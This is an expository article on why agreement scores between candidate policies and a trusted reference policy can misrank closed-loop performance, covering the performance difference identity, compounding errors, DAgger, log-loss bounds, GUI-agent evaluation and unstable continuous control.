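# When Agreement with a Reference Policy Misranks Closed-Loop Performance

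## Policies, returns and agreement scores

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Examples include the network that moves a robot arm, the planner in a self-driving car and the table that sets a hotel's room rate. Developers usually have several policies to choose from, because training produces a series of saved versions (checkpoints) and every change to the data or the design adds more. They can find the best one by running each policy and scoring the results, but this takes a lot of work. A trial on a real robot takes minutes of attention and a reset by hand (Cowling, 2026, *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*), and Kim, Nah and Lee (2026, *RACE*) ran 1,800 such trials to score ten checkpoints on each of six tasks. With cars or medical treatment, testing a bad policy can also hurt someone.

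The easier way is to measure how closely each policy's actions match those of a policy that people already trust, such as a human expert or an approved rule. The trusted policy is called the reference policy, the others are candidate policies, and the measure of closeness is an agreement score. Such scores can rank policies in the wrong order. In its main comparison, *When Aggregate Alignment Misleads* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) sets four pricing policies beside a trusted rule in a simulated hotel. The policy whose overall mix of prices was closest to the rule's earned the least revenue of the four.

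### A week with a house plant

A small example helps define the terms. A plant owner is away from Monday to Friday and has to choose a house-sitter. Each morning the soil is moist or dry, and the sitter either waters the plant or skips watering. Watering leaves the soil moist the next morning. Skipping on a moist morning leaves the soil dry the next morning, and skipping on a dry morning makes the plant wilt permanently. Each morning earns 2 points if the soil is moist, 1 if it is dry and 0 if the plant has wilted. The soil is moist on Monday.

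The state is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next, which here is the day and the condition of the soil. The action is to water or to skip, and a policy assigns an action to each state. An episode is one full run, from Monday to Friday. The return, usually written *J*, is the total reward over an episode. If outcomes are partly random, *J* is the average total.

The reference policy is an experienced gardener who waters only when the soil is dry. From Monday to Friday, she finds the soil moist, dry, moist, dry and moist, and her return is 8. A policy's state distribution is how often it meets each state when it runs by itself. Hers includes dry soil on Tuesdays and Thursdays but no wilted plants.

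Suppose the owner keeps a diary. She can read each entry to a would-be sitter ("Tuesday, soil dry") and ask what the sitter would do. This is an open-loop test, because the situations come from a record and the sitter's answers do not change them. In a closed-loop test, the sitter looks after the plant itself. If the sitter skips watering on Tuesday, the plant is wilted on Wednesday, and the result for the whole week counts. Driving research also uses both kinds of test. Open-loop tests measure how far a planned path lies from the one a recorded driver took. They are easy to run and repeat, but Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that such distances often fail to capture collisions, progress along the route and recovery from the planner's own mistakes.

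### Families of agreement score

The simplest agreement score is the match rate, the share of decisions on which candidate and reference choose the same action. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, work with its complement, the rate of disagreement:

$$L(\pi)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Pr_{s_h\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\pi(s_h)\neq\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_h)\right]$$

Here *H* is the number of steps in an episode, and π(*s*) is the action that policy π takes in state *s*. The subscript under the probability means that the states come from runs of the reference policy.

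Robot arms and steering wheels have continuous actions, which almost never match exactly, so researchers measure a distance instead. Cowling uses the mean absolute error:

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{NKD}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\left|\hat a_{n,k,d}-a_{n,k,d}\right|$$

*N* is the number of recorded camera frames, *K* the number of future steps the policy carries out before it plans again, and *D* the number of joints in the arm. The candidate's action is *â* and the demonstrated action is *a*. Mean squared error squares each difference, so one error of 1.0 adds ten times as much as ten errors of 0.1 combined, while in mean absolute error they add the same amount. Either metric, computed on demonstrations not used in training, gives the held-out action error. The states again come from the reference policy.

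Small choices in how these averages are computed change the result. Kim and colleagues average within each demonstration first and then across demonstrations, so that long demonstrations don't count for more than short ones. They also warn that a single distance over the whole action adds centimetres to degrees, so the component with the larger numbers dominates. Cowling scored one type of policy over 100 planned steps and another over 24. Because errors grow further into the future, the raw scores of the two types are not directly comparable.

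Log loss suits policies that give each action a probability:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\pi(a_n\mid s_n)$$

If a candidate gives the recorded action a probability of 0.9, its loss for that step is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6. Here too, the recorded states come from the reference policy. Many current robot policies are generative models trained with a related loss, which measures how well the network restores a deliberately corrupted demonstration. This loss is a poor guide to the actions the policy finally produces. For such policies, Cowling reports that two agreement scores on the same held-out recordings moved in opposite directions during training. The loss rose two- to five-fold, while the action error fell by as much as 29%.

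The last family drops the pairing of decisions and compares overall habits. Let *p*(*a*) be the share of the time that the candidate takes action *a*, and *q*(*a*) the reference's share. The distance between the two histograms is

$$D_1(p,q)=\sum_a\left|p(a)-q(a)\right|$$

and runs from 0 (identical mixes) to 2 (no action in common). Zhu and Chang compute it in three ways. The pooled version lumps all episodes together, and the episode version compares the mixes within each episode and then averages. Both take each policy's actions from its own closed-loop runs, so they need a simulator or a trial. The reference-state version asks what the candidate would do in the states that the reference policy visited, sorted into twelve regions.

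Five would-be sitters illustrate these scores. Each waters on fixed days, regardless of how the soil looks. The match rate uses the gardener's diary, and the histogram distance uses each sitter's own week.

| Waters on | Match rate | Histogram distance | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tue, Thu (the gardener) | 100% | 0 | 8 |
| Every day | 40% | 1.2 | 10 |
| Tue, Thu, Fri | 80% | 0.4 | 8 |
| Tue | 80% | 0.4 | 6 |
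| Thu | 80% | 0.4 | 3 |
| Thu, Fri | 60% | 0 | 3 |

The best sitter ranks last on both agreement scores. The sitter ranked first by histogram distance lets the plant die on Wednesday and then waters it twice.

### The performance difference identity

An exact formula links the returns of any two policies and shows what an agreement score would have to measure. It uses the advantage of an action, which is how much better or worse that action is than the reference policy's own choice, if the reference policy takes over afterwards. If *V*(*s*) is the return that the reference collects from state *s* onwards, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the return when the first action is *a* and the reference does the rest, then the advantage is *A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*). On a dry Tuesday, the gardener would collect 6 more points. Someone who skips that morning gets 1 point and then a dead plant, so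 skipping has an advantage of −5. On a dry Thursday, less of the week is left, so skipping has an advantage of −2.

The performance difference identity is then

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{(s_t,a_t)\sim\pi}\left[A_{\text{ref}}(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

How much better or worse the candidate does than the reference over the *T* steps of an episode is the sum of the reference's advantages for the actions the candidate takes, averaged over the states the candidate visits.

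To see why this holds, suppose the candidate acts on Monday and the gardener takes over on Tuesday. Then suppose the gardener takes over on Wednesday instead, and so on until the candidate has the whole week. Each day's delay changes the return by the advantage of one more of the candidate's actions, in the state the candidate has reached by then. For the sitter who waters every day, the successive returns are 8, 9, 9, 10 and 10. The gardener alone gets 8, so the advantages are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, which add up to the 2-point difference between the sitters. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives a similarly short algebraic proof. Each advantage is the expected reward at that step, plus the reference's value in the next state, minus its value in the present one. When the advantages are summed along a run, the values cancel in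 pairs, leaving the candidate's total reward minus the reference's value at the start.

The identity goes back to *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002), which used it to evaluate the output of an algorithm that improves a policy in cautious steps. That version is for tasks that never end, where a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^*t*, with γ below 1. The sum over steps becomes an average over the discounted state distribution, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) lists the 2002 paper as one of the first references for the identity and calls versions for fixed-length episodes, like the one above, ubiquitous. The identity does not require either policy to be good.

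Set beside it, an agreement score departs from the return in four ways.

Agreement scores on recorded data average over the reference's state distribution, but the identity needs the candidate's. In the diary, the daily waterer differs from the gardener on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and on those mornings an extra watering has an advantage of exactly zero. Averaging the true advantages over the diary would therefore predict a return of 8. The extra 2 points come from Tuesday and Thursday mornings with moist soil, which the diary does not contain. *Muesli* (2021) splits the identity into the advantage over the reference's states and a correction for the change in how often each state comes up. Kakade and Langford call the problem a "measure mismatch". The mismatch can also grow when a small error leads a policy into states where it errs more (compounding error).

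The match rate leaves out the size of each advantage. Three sitters each match the diary on four days out of five, so all three score 80%, but on the remaining day one loses nothing, another loses 2 points and the third loses 5. An action error does have a size, but it is measured in centimetres or degrees and need not correspond to the points lost. In a hypothetical example from Kim and colleagues, one policy copies a demonstration almost perfectly and then drops the object out of the robot's reach, while another strays a little at many steps but finishes the job. The first can easily have the lower average error.

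The agreement score also doesn't show whether a difference from the reference helps or hurts, since any difference lowers it. This matters when the reference can be wrong, and the gardener's rule does worse than daily watering. Foster and colleagues explicitly allow the expert to be any policy, and Zhu and Chang present their hotel rule as a point of comparison without claiming it is optimal. Measuring the match rate on the states the evaluated policy actually reaches would not fix this. Under daily watering, the soil is moist every morning, so the gardener would always skip and the two policies agree 0% of the time.

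A score may also compare totals instead of individual decisions. The sitter who waters on Thursday and Friday uses the can as often as the gardener does, so the histogram distance is zero. But the identity depends on what each action was worth on the morning the sitter took it, and has no term for how often an action occurs over the week.

If a candidate acts as the reference does in every state the reference can reach, it never leaves those states, every advantage is zero, and the two policies have equal returns. Real candidates agree only partly, and the identity shows how much their returns can then differ from the reference's. The discussion below is organised around the four departures (states, size, sign and totals).

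### Rank correlation and selection regret

Most studies of agreement scores ask how well the score orders a set of policies whose closed-loop results are known. Two measures dominate. The first is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. Rank the policies by the score and again by the return, take the difference *d* between each policy's two ranks, and, if there are no ties, compute

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

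for *n* policies. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and a score that has nothing to do with the return gives something near 0. The second is selection regret, the return lost by choosing the policy that the score ranks first instead of the best one available. *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (2020) calls measures of the first sort ordinal, because only the order counts, and measures like regret cardinal, because the size of the loss counts.

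The two can disagree completely. Take five robot policies and two scores:

| Policy | Success rate | Rank by score X | Rank by score Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 2 | 1 |
| B | 50% | 1 | 5 |
| C | 45% | 3 | 4 |
| D | 40% | 4 | 3 |
| E | 35% | 5 | 2 |

Score X swaps the neighbouring policies A and B but ranks the rest correctly, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and ρ is 0.9. Choosing a policy by score X still loses 40 percentage points of success, because it selects B instead of A. Score Y ranks the best policy first and puts the others in the wrong order, which gives it a ρ of 0 but no regret.

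Real scores can also correlate well with performance and still pick a poor policy. When the score is an error, lower is better, so a good score has a ρ close to −1. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions of squared action error on 27 simulated robot policies. The plain version had a ρ of −0.61, but its first choice fell 42.5 percentage points short of the best policy. Two refined versions had nearly the same correlation, −0.78 and −0.80, but one had a regret of 25.8 points and the other had none. On tasks that were absent from training, the score with the slightly better correlation (−0.69 against −0.67) had a regret of 12 points, and the other again had none. The correlation can also have the wrong sign. Among the five kinds of policy that Cowling trained on 200 demonstrations, ρ was +0.90, so policies with lower held-out error tended to be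 less successful on the robot.

Correlations over a handful of policies are also somewhat unreliable. One group in Huang and colleagues' study has only three policies, and although the refined score ranks them perfectly, a random ordering would do the same one time in six.

Some measures are meant to combine order and size. Kim and colleagues divide the regret by the gap between the best and the worst policy, which turns the 40 points above into 0.73 and allows comparison between easy and hard tasks. They also report the mean maximum rank violation, which takes the largest gap in success rate between each policy and any policy that the score ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these gaps over all policies. Score X gets 16 points and score Y gets 10, so score Y is better by this measure even though it has no rank correlation.

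The choice of measure depends on how the score will be used. If the top-ranked policy will be deployed directly, regret is the loss that matters. Often, though, the score is only used to pick a shortlist for real trials. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Paine, Paduraru and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines regret@*k*, the gap between the best policy overall and the best among the top *k*. With a shortlist of two, score X has zero regret because A is on the list. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a study of healthcare settings, reports rank correlation alongside regret to indicate whether a method can find a promising subset.

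Testing a shortlist can itself do harm when the trials are real. Ranking by score Y would put E, the worst policy, in the second trial slot. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues, 2023) constructs a case in which two scoring methods have the same rank correlation (0.413) and the same regret (zero). One method undervalues some good policies, while the other overvalues some bad ones, which would then be tried on customers or patients.

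## How single errors compound over a task

A policy that makes a mistake can end up in a state that the reference policy never visits, and an agreement score computed on recordings of the reference doesn't show how the policy acts there. Ross and Bagnell (2010) calculated how many points such mistakes can lose in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose a task has *T* steps, each worth between 0 and 1 point, and the candidate disagrees with the reference on a share *e* of the states the reference visits. The candidate can then score up to about *e* times *T*² points less than the reference.

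### The quadratic bound

Janson (2024), in *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning*, a set of Harvard lecture slides, derives the bound in a few lines. The proof takes the performance difference identity and swaps the two policies. The reference now supplies the states and the actions, and the candidate supplies the advantages:

$$J(\pi_{\text{ref}})-J(\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[A_{\pi}(s_t,\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_t))\right]$$

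Here *A*<sub>π</sub> is the advantage over the candidate's own choice, with the candidate taking over afterwards. It is zero where the two policies agree. Where they disagree, the advantage is at most *T*, because the whole task is worth no more than that. A run of the reference policy contains *Te* disagreements on average, so

$$J(\pi_{\text{ref}})-J(\pi)\le Te\times T=T^2e$$

One factor of *T* comes from the number of errors, and the other from the most points each error can lose. An error near the end can affect only the remaining steps, so counting only those steps roughly halves the bound if errors are equally likely at every step. The bound still allows large losses. At 99% agreement on a 100-step task, *T*²*e* is 100 points, the value of the entire task. With continuous actions, such as joint angles, small errors can grow exponentially.

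The actual loss could be far smaller than the bound, but Janson gives a three-state example in which it isn't. From the starting state, one action leads to a good state that pays 1 point per step, and the other leads to a bad state that pays nothing. The reference always goes to the good state and stays there, earning *T* − 1 points. The candidate does the same, except that with probability *Te* it takes the wrong first action and then stays in the bad state.

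On the reference's states, the candidate can disagree only at the first of the *T* steps, so its average disagreement rate is *Te*/*T* = *e*. Its expected loss is *Te*(*T* − 1), which is almost *T*²*e*. If *T* is 100 and the candidate goes wrong in half of its runs, it agrees with the reference 99.5% of the time but loses 49.5 of the 99 points on average. The reference would act differently in the bad state, but it never goes there, so the recordings never include this disagreement.

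Errors can also compound without a permanent trap. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time. During training, the program receives the correct previous item. Afterwards it has to rely on its own previous prediction, so one error makes the following predictions wrong too, until another error cancels it. By the formula quoted there, a program that errs 1% of the time on correct inputs makes about 29 mistakes in a sequence of 100, instead of 1.

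### A rank reversal that depends on length

In a hypothetical task, each correct step earns 1 point. Policy A errs on 1% of steps and earns nothing from its first error onwards. Policy B errs on 5% of steps, but each error loses only that step's point. Errors at different steps are independent. On recorded states, A agrees with the reference policy 99% of the time and B 95%.

A earns the point at step *t* only if it has made no error up to then, which has a probability of 0.99^*t*. Over 100 steps, its return is

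$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}0.99^t=\frac{0.99\,(1-0.99^{100})}{0.01}\approx 62.8$$

B's return is 100 × 0.95 = 95. The order of the two depends on the length of the task:

| Steps | Return of A (99% agreement) | Return of B (95% agreement) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.85 | 4.75 |
| 10 | 9.47 | 9.50 |
| 100 | 62.8 | 95 |
| 500 | 98.3 | 475 |

Policy A performs better on tasks of up to nine steps, and policy B performs better on longer ones. A developer who checked the agreement score against a few five-step trials would find that it ranked the policies correctly, and could then wrongly choose A for the full task.

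### Recoverability and DAgger

A and B differ in whether a run recovers after an error. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell describe this with a number *u*, the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the reference policy takes over immediately afterwards. A task is recoverable if *u* is small and doesn't grow with the length of the task. In the house-plant example, *u* is 5, the reward lost by not watering on a dry Tuesday. A longer holiday would make *u* larger, because a wilted plant earns nothing for the rest of the holiday.

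Let *e*′ be the candidate's disagreement rate on the states that it reaches itself. Then

$$J(\pi_{\text{ref}})-J(\pi)\le u\,T\,e'$$

This follows from the original form of the identity, which averages over the candidate's states. A run contains *Te*′ disagreements on average, and each adds at most *u* to the loss. If *u* is about 1, the loss grows at most in proportion to *T*. If one error can ruin the rest of the run, *u* is about *T* and the bound is quadratic in *T* again.

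Policy A could come from either kind of task. In one, its first error does permanent damage, such as breaking a glass, and even the reference could earn no more points. A might still agree with the reference on 99% of the remaining steps, so measuring agreement on A's own states wouldn't reveal the problem. In the other, the reference could start earning points again at once, so *u* is 1, but A has never seen the situation after an error and keeps choosing wrongly. A disagrees with the reference on 37.2% of the steps in its own runs, so its agreement there falls to 62.8%, against 95% for B, and agreement measured this way ranks the two correctly.

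Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's training algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), collects the reference policy's actions in states the learner reaches. It first trains a policy on recordings of the reference, an expert. It then runs that policy, asks the expert for the right action in every state the policy reached, adds the answers to the data and trains a new policy on all of it. The cycle repeats, and the algorithm returns the policy that does best on validation. In early rounds, the expert can control some of the steps, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the data with states that a better one would never reach.

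The guarantee comes from the theory of online learning. Each new policy is the best fit to the states that all earlier policies reached. Over many rounds, the policies' errors, each measured on that policy's own states, average close to ε, the lowest error that any single policy could have had on the pooled states. At least one policy must therefore have an error of about ε on the states it reaches itself. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to *uT*, the best policy loses at most *uT*ε plus a constant. Because the expert also gives answers in the states that follow an error, ε covers those states, which *e* mostly does not. In tests on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than earlier methods.

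A developer can use the same procedure to evaluate a finished policy, by running it and querying the reference on the states the policy reaches. This is more demanding than reading recordings, because someone has to carry out the runs and the reference has to be available to query.

### The reply from log loss

The gap between *T*² and *T* long seemed a good reason to use interactive methods such as DAgger rather than train on recordings alone. Foster and colleagues argued that much of the gap comes from a loose analysis of training on recordings. They assume that the policy class (the set of policies considered in training) contains the expert, that training minimises log loss, and that the total reward of a run lies between 0 and some number *R*. The number of demonstrations needed to come within a given distance of the expert's return then depends on *R* and the size of the class, but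 not on the number of steps.

As a simple case, suppose that all policies are deterministic and that training picks a candidate that matches every action in *n* recorded runs. The candidate acts exactly as the expert would until they first disagree, so it can lose points only in runs that contain a disagreement, and at most *R* points in each. If *p* is the share of the expert's runs in which the candidate would disagree at least once, the expected loss is at most *Rp*.

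A policy with a high *p* is unlikely to survive training. It matches one recorded run with probability 1 − *p* and all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is at most exp(−*pn*). If the class contains |Π| policies, the chance that any policy with *p* above log(|Π|/δ)/*n* matches all the recordings is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$J(\pi_{\text{ref}})-J(\pi)\le R\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

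With a million policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 1%, *p* is at most 1.8%, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand. The older analysis bounded the error per step and multiplied by *T*² to get to the return, while the newer one works with whole runs from the start.

Log loss extends the argument to policies that give each action a probability. The sum of the log losses over a run is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy would choose the whole recorded sequence of actions, so minimising it fits complete runs. If the expert acts randomly, the guarantee still holds but can improve more slowly as demonstrations are added.

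Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by cloning trained experts in Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and in the Atari game BeamRider, with episodes of different lengths. With total reward on a common scale, the loss for a given number of demonstrations didn't grow with episode length.

The quadratic bound still holds. If each step is worth up to 1 point, *R* equals *T*, and *p* can be as high as *Te*, so *Rp* can again reach *T*²*e*. Foster and colleagues' result limits how much a policy loses after training on *n* demonstrations, but it doesn't convert a measured agreement score into a return. Over 100 steps, 99% agreement could mean that the policy disagrees with the reference at every step of one run in a hundred, so *p* is 1%, or at one step of every run, so *p* is 100%. A high *p* isn't necessarily harmful. Policy B, for example, disagrees somewhere in 99.4% of runs and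 still scores 95 points.

Practical evaluations also tend to break these assumptions. Developers often compare candidates from different training methods, including reinforcement learning, but the guarantee covers only the policy that log-loss training selects. Human experts may act on things the policy can't observe, such as the weight of an object in the hand, so the policy class may not contain the expert. The class can also grow with the length of the task if a policy has separate parameters for each step, though using a single network for all steps avoids this.

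The guarantee also requires the world to respond to actions in the same way during training and deployment. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, point out that if deployment includes states that never occurred in training, even unlimited demonstrations don't determine what to do there. Their method lets the policy stop. It keeps a small set of other policies that fit the demonstrations equally well and ends the run as soon as one of them would act differently from the deployed policy. Choosing that set requires recordings of the states the expert visits in the new environment, but not the expert's actions. For deterministic policies, the method again has a guarantee that doesn't grow with the number of steps if total costs are bounded, but it covers only what happens before the policy stops.

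### Step accuracy and completed tasks in language-model agents

Researchers have measured both agreement and closed-loop success for language-model agents that operate websites and phones. To measure agreement offline, they show the agent one screen at a time from a recorded human run and have it predict the next action. On AndroidControl, a dataset of recorded phone tasks, *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) counts a step as correct only if both the type of action and its details match the recording. A click must land inside the target's box, typed text must match the recorded text, and a scroll must go in the same direction. Mind2Web, a similar dataset for websites, also has a score for whole tasks, and *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024) explains that the agent gets credit for a task only if every step is correct.

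In the closed-loop test, the agent operates a working device or website, and the score is the share of tasks it completes. AndroidWorld, which *Code2World* (2026) uses alongside AndroidControl, has 116 tasks in 20 apps on a live emulator. *PersonalAlign* (2026) relies mainly on offline scores instead, because many everyday apps won't run on emulators and live tests would therefore require real phones and a person to check every result.

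An agent that gets 95% of steps right would complete a 20-step task with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%, if four assumptions held: only the recorded action is right, one wrong step ruins the task, errors are independent, and the agent is as accurate on the screens it reaches itself as on recorded ones. Real agents depart from all four, and some departures raise the success rate while others lower it.

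Most tasks have more than one solution. A user can find a product through a menu or a search box, but the recording shows only one of these. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) therefore calls the offline whole-task score a lower bound on true success, and cites an agent that scored 12% offline and 36% online. As in the log-loss argument, an agent that matches every recorded step will also complete the live task, but one that departs from the recording may still complete it.

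The lower bound holds only if the website still works as it did when the annotators recorded it. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated solutions. They built a replacement, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live sites. They also showed that alternative routes can be short. An agent that only typed a query into Google and opened one of the results solved 51% of 100 tasks sampled from WebVoyager, a widely used test on live websites. On a sample from Online-Mind2Web, the same agent solved 22%. It solved nearly half of the tasks that take a person five steps or fewer, but only 3% of those that take eleven or more.

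Live agents can also retry. If the agent in the 20-step example notices and undoes half of its errors, only 2.5% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and the expected success rate rises from 36% to 60%. An offline test can't measure this skill, because the next recorded screen shows the result of the human's action, so the agent never sees its own mistake. Retries help less when errors are correlated, since an agent that misreads a button once is likely to misread it again.

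Correlation between errors can also raise the success rate. Suppose the agent is perfect on half of the tasks and gets 90% of steps right on the other half. Its step accuracy is still 95%, but it completes about 56% of 20-step tasks, because its errors are concentrated in tasks it would probably have failed anyway. At the extreme, all the errors could fall on one task in twenty, and the agent would complete the other 95%. The position of the errors also matters, since a driving model can match the human driver on long straight stretches and still fail the turns.

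The main effect in the other direction is the one behind the quadratic bound, a drop in accuracy on screens that the agent reaches itself. If accuracy on those screens falls from 95% to 90%, the expected success rate drops to 12%. In *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer measured how far agents that fix software bugs drift from the expert they learned to imitate. The experiment converted the history of each run up to a given turn into a numerical summary, then compared the students' summaries with the expert's. The difference grew turn by turn, at a similar pace for models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Separate runs of the expert stayed close to one another, so the growth wasn't just normal variation between runs. A difference in history can come from a valid alternative approach rather than a mistake, but it still takes the student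 away from its training data.

Lauffer's remedy adapts DAgger. The student starts a task, and the expert takes over partway through, continuing from whatever the student has done. The method keeps only runs whose final code passes the tests, and trains the student only on the expert's part. At both model sizes, the resulting agents fixed more bugs than agents trained on the expert's complete runs. Training on the student's own successful runs often made things worse, because even runs that passed the tests contained bad habits such as repeating the same action.

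Since these effects differ from agent to agent, step accuracy can rank agents in the wrong order. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024) reports an early case. GPT-4 did much worse on recorded steps than FLAN-T5-XL, a smaller model fine-tuned for the task, but completed 4.4 percentage points more tasks on live websites. Fine-tuning probably taught the smaller model the annotators' habits, which help more when actions are compared with recordings than on a live site. *WebCanvas* (2024) avoids giving fine-tuned models this advantage by checking whether a live agent reaches certain intermediate states, whatever actions it takes.

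Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, compared six models on recorded steps and on AndroidWorld. The rank correlation was 0.66, but two of the models show how far apart the scores can be:

| Model | Recorded steps matched | Live tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 56.7% | 13% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 54.5% | 52% |

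The model with the slightly lower step accuracy completed four times as many tasks. Multiplying step accuracies predicts task success badly here too. At 55% per step, it would predict only 5% success on even a five-step task. The two tests used different tasks, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

Qu and colleagues also tried a simple improvement to offline testing. An ordinary offline test gives the agent a history of someone else's actions and none of its own reasoning. Their semi-online test keeps the agent's own actions and reasoning in the history wherever they match the recording, and uses the recorded ones elsewhere. This raised the rank correlation with live success from 0.66 to 0.77, and *R*² (the share of variation in live success that a fitted curve accounts for) from 0.48 to 0.62. *UI-S1* (2025) had reported a much larger gain from a similar metric, from 0.470 to 0.934.

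The ordinary score is similarly weak in both studies, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. With six models, a random ordering would reach a rank correlation of 0.66 about one time in eleven and 0.77 about one time in twenty. Qu and colleagues describe their test as an approximation of live evaluation, not a replacement for it. The test's screens still come from the recording, so it can't show what an agent does after a mistake.

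Training can also change how well step accuracy predicts live success. Reinforcement learning on recorded steps usually rewards an agent for matching the recorded action, which penalises valid alternatives. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *GUI-Libra* that this makes step accuracy a weak predictor of live success. Many recent training recipes have dropped the usual penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model. When Yang and colleagues restored a moderate penalty, step accuracy predicted live success better.

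## How dynamics and controllers amplify small action errors

The guarantees for DAgger and log loss count the steps or runs on which a candidate chooses exactly the same action as the reference. A joint angle can take any value in a range, so a learned policy almost never matches the expert's value exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, give a simple example. The expert's action is an unknown function of a number between 0 and 1, with a slope of at most 1. From *n* error-free examples, a learner can predict the action to within about 1/*n*, but its expected error rate is still 100% if only exact matches count.

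In Foster and colleagues' argument, *p* (the share of runs with at least one disagreement) would then be 1, and the bound would allow a total loss of performance. Rounding all actions to a grid would make exact matches possible again, but it would also introduce small errors that can grow.

A useful guarantee must therefore depend on the size of the errors. Suppose changing an action by one unit changes the remaining return by at most *K* points when the candidate chooses all later actions. By the performance difference identity, the candidate's return is then below the reference's by at most *K* times the candidate's total action error on the reference's states. *K* depends on what happens after an error.

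### Stable systems and unstable imitators

In a stable system, the effects of a disturbance fade over time. If a deviation shrinks by 10% per step and the policy adds an error of 0.01 at every step, the total deviation never exceeds 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, no matter how long the run lasts. When the system is stable under the candidate's control, *K* doesn't grow with the length of the task.

Stability under the expert's control doesn't guarantee this. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed a family of problems in which the system is stable when left alone and also when the expert controls it. The expert is smooth and deterministic. With *n* demonstrations, a learner can get its total action error on the expert's states down to about ε<sub>*n*</sub>, which shrinks as *n* grows. But for any algorithm that returns a "simple" policy, at least one problem in the family has an expected closed-loop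 loss of at least

$$C\,\min\left\{1.05^{H}\,\varepsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}$$

*H* is the number of steps and *C* is a constant. A simple policy reacts only to the current state, and any random noise in its actions is the same in every state. Its average action must also vary smoothly; *L* limits the slope and *M* limits the curvature. Since 1.05^100 is about 130 and 1.05^200 is about 17,000, the loss can grow far faster than the *T*² of the discrete case, until it reaches the limit set by the second term.

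The result holds no matter how the algorithm uses the demonstrations, so it also covers offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data and rewards. But it is a worst-case result and doesn't show how often such problems occur on real robots.

### Two systems with the same demonstrations

The proof uses two systems that look identical in the expert's recordings but need opposite corrections. With one convenient choice of numbers, the state has two coordinates, *x* and *y*, and the policy chooses two actions, *u* and *v*. The next state is:

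| | Next *x* | Next *y* |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 1.5*x* + 0.75*y* + *u* | −0.75*x* + *v* |
| System B | −0.875*x* + 0.75*y* + *u* | *v* |

In the recordings from this part of the task, *x* is always 0 and the expert plays *u* = −0.75*y*, which keeps *x* at 0. An imitator that copies this and reacts smoothly to *x* will play roughly *u* = *ax* − 0.75*y*, but the recordings contain no information about *a*. Each step then multiplies a deviation in *x* by 1.5 + *a* in system A and by *a* − 0.875 in system B. The deviation shrinks in A only if *a* is between −2.5 and −0.5, and in B only if *a* is between −0.125 and 1.875, so no value of *a* works for both. With the best compromise, the deviation grows by a factor of about 1.19 per step in either system, or about 31 over 20 steps.

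System A is stable when left alone because a positive *x* makes *y* negative, which then pushes *x* back. The expert's −0.75*y* term cancels this effect, and the expert compensates by correcting *x* directly. The imitator reproduces the cancellation but was never trained on examples of the correction.

The first small deviation comes from another part of the task, where the expert has to cancel an unknown curved function. The expert does this exactly, but the imitator makes a small error. If the learner knew the dynamics, it could consider only policies that keep the system stable.

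When Simchowitz and colleagues trained policies on a problem of this kind, validation loss fell during training while closed-loop cost rose. Random actions, which an agreement score would have ranked last, did worse than the learned policies at first but better over longer runs, because the system's own stability stopped their effects from accumulating.

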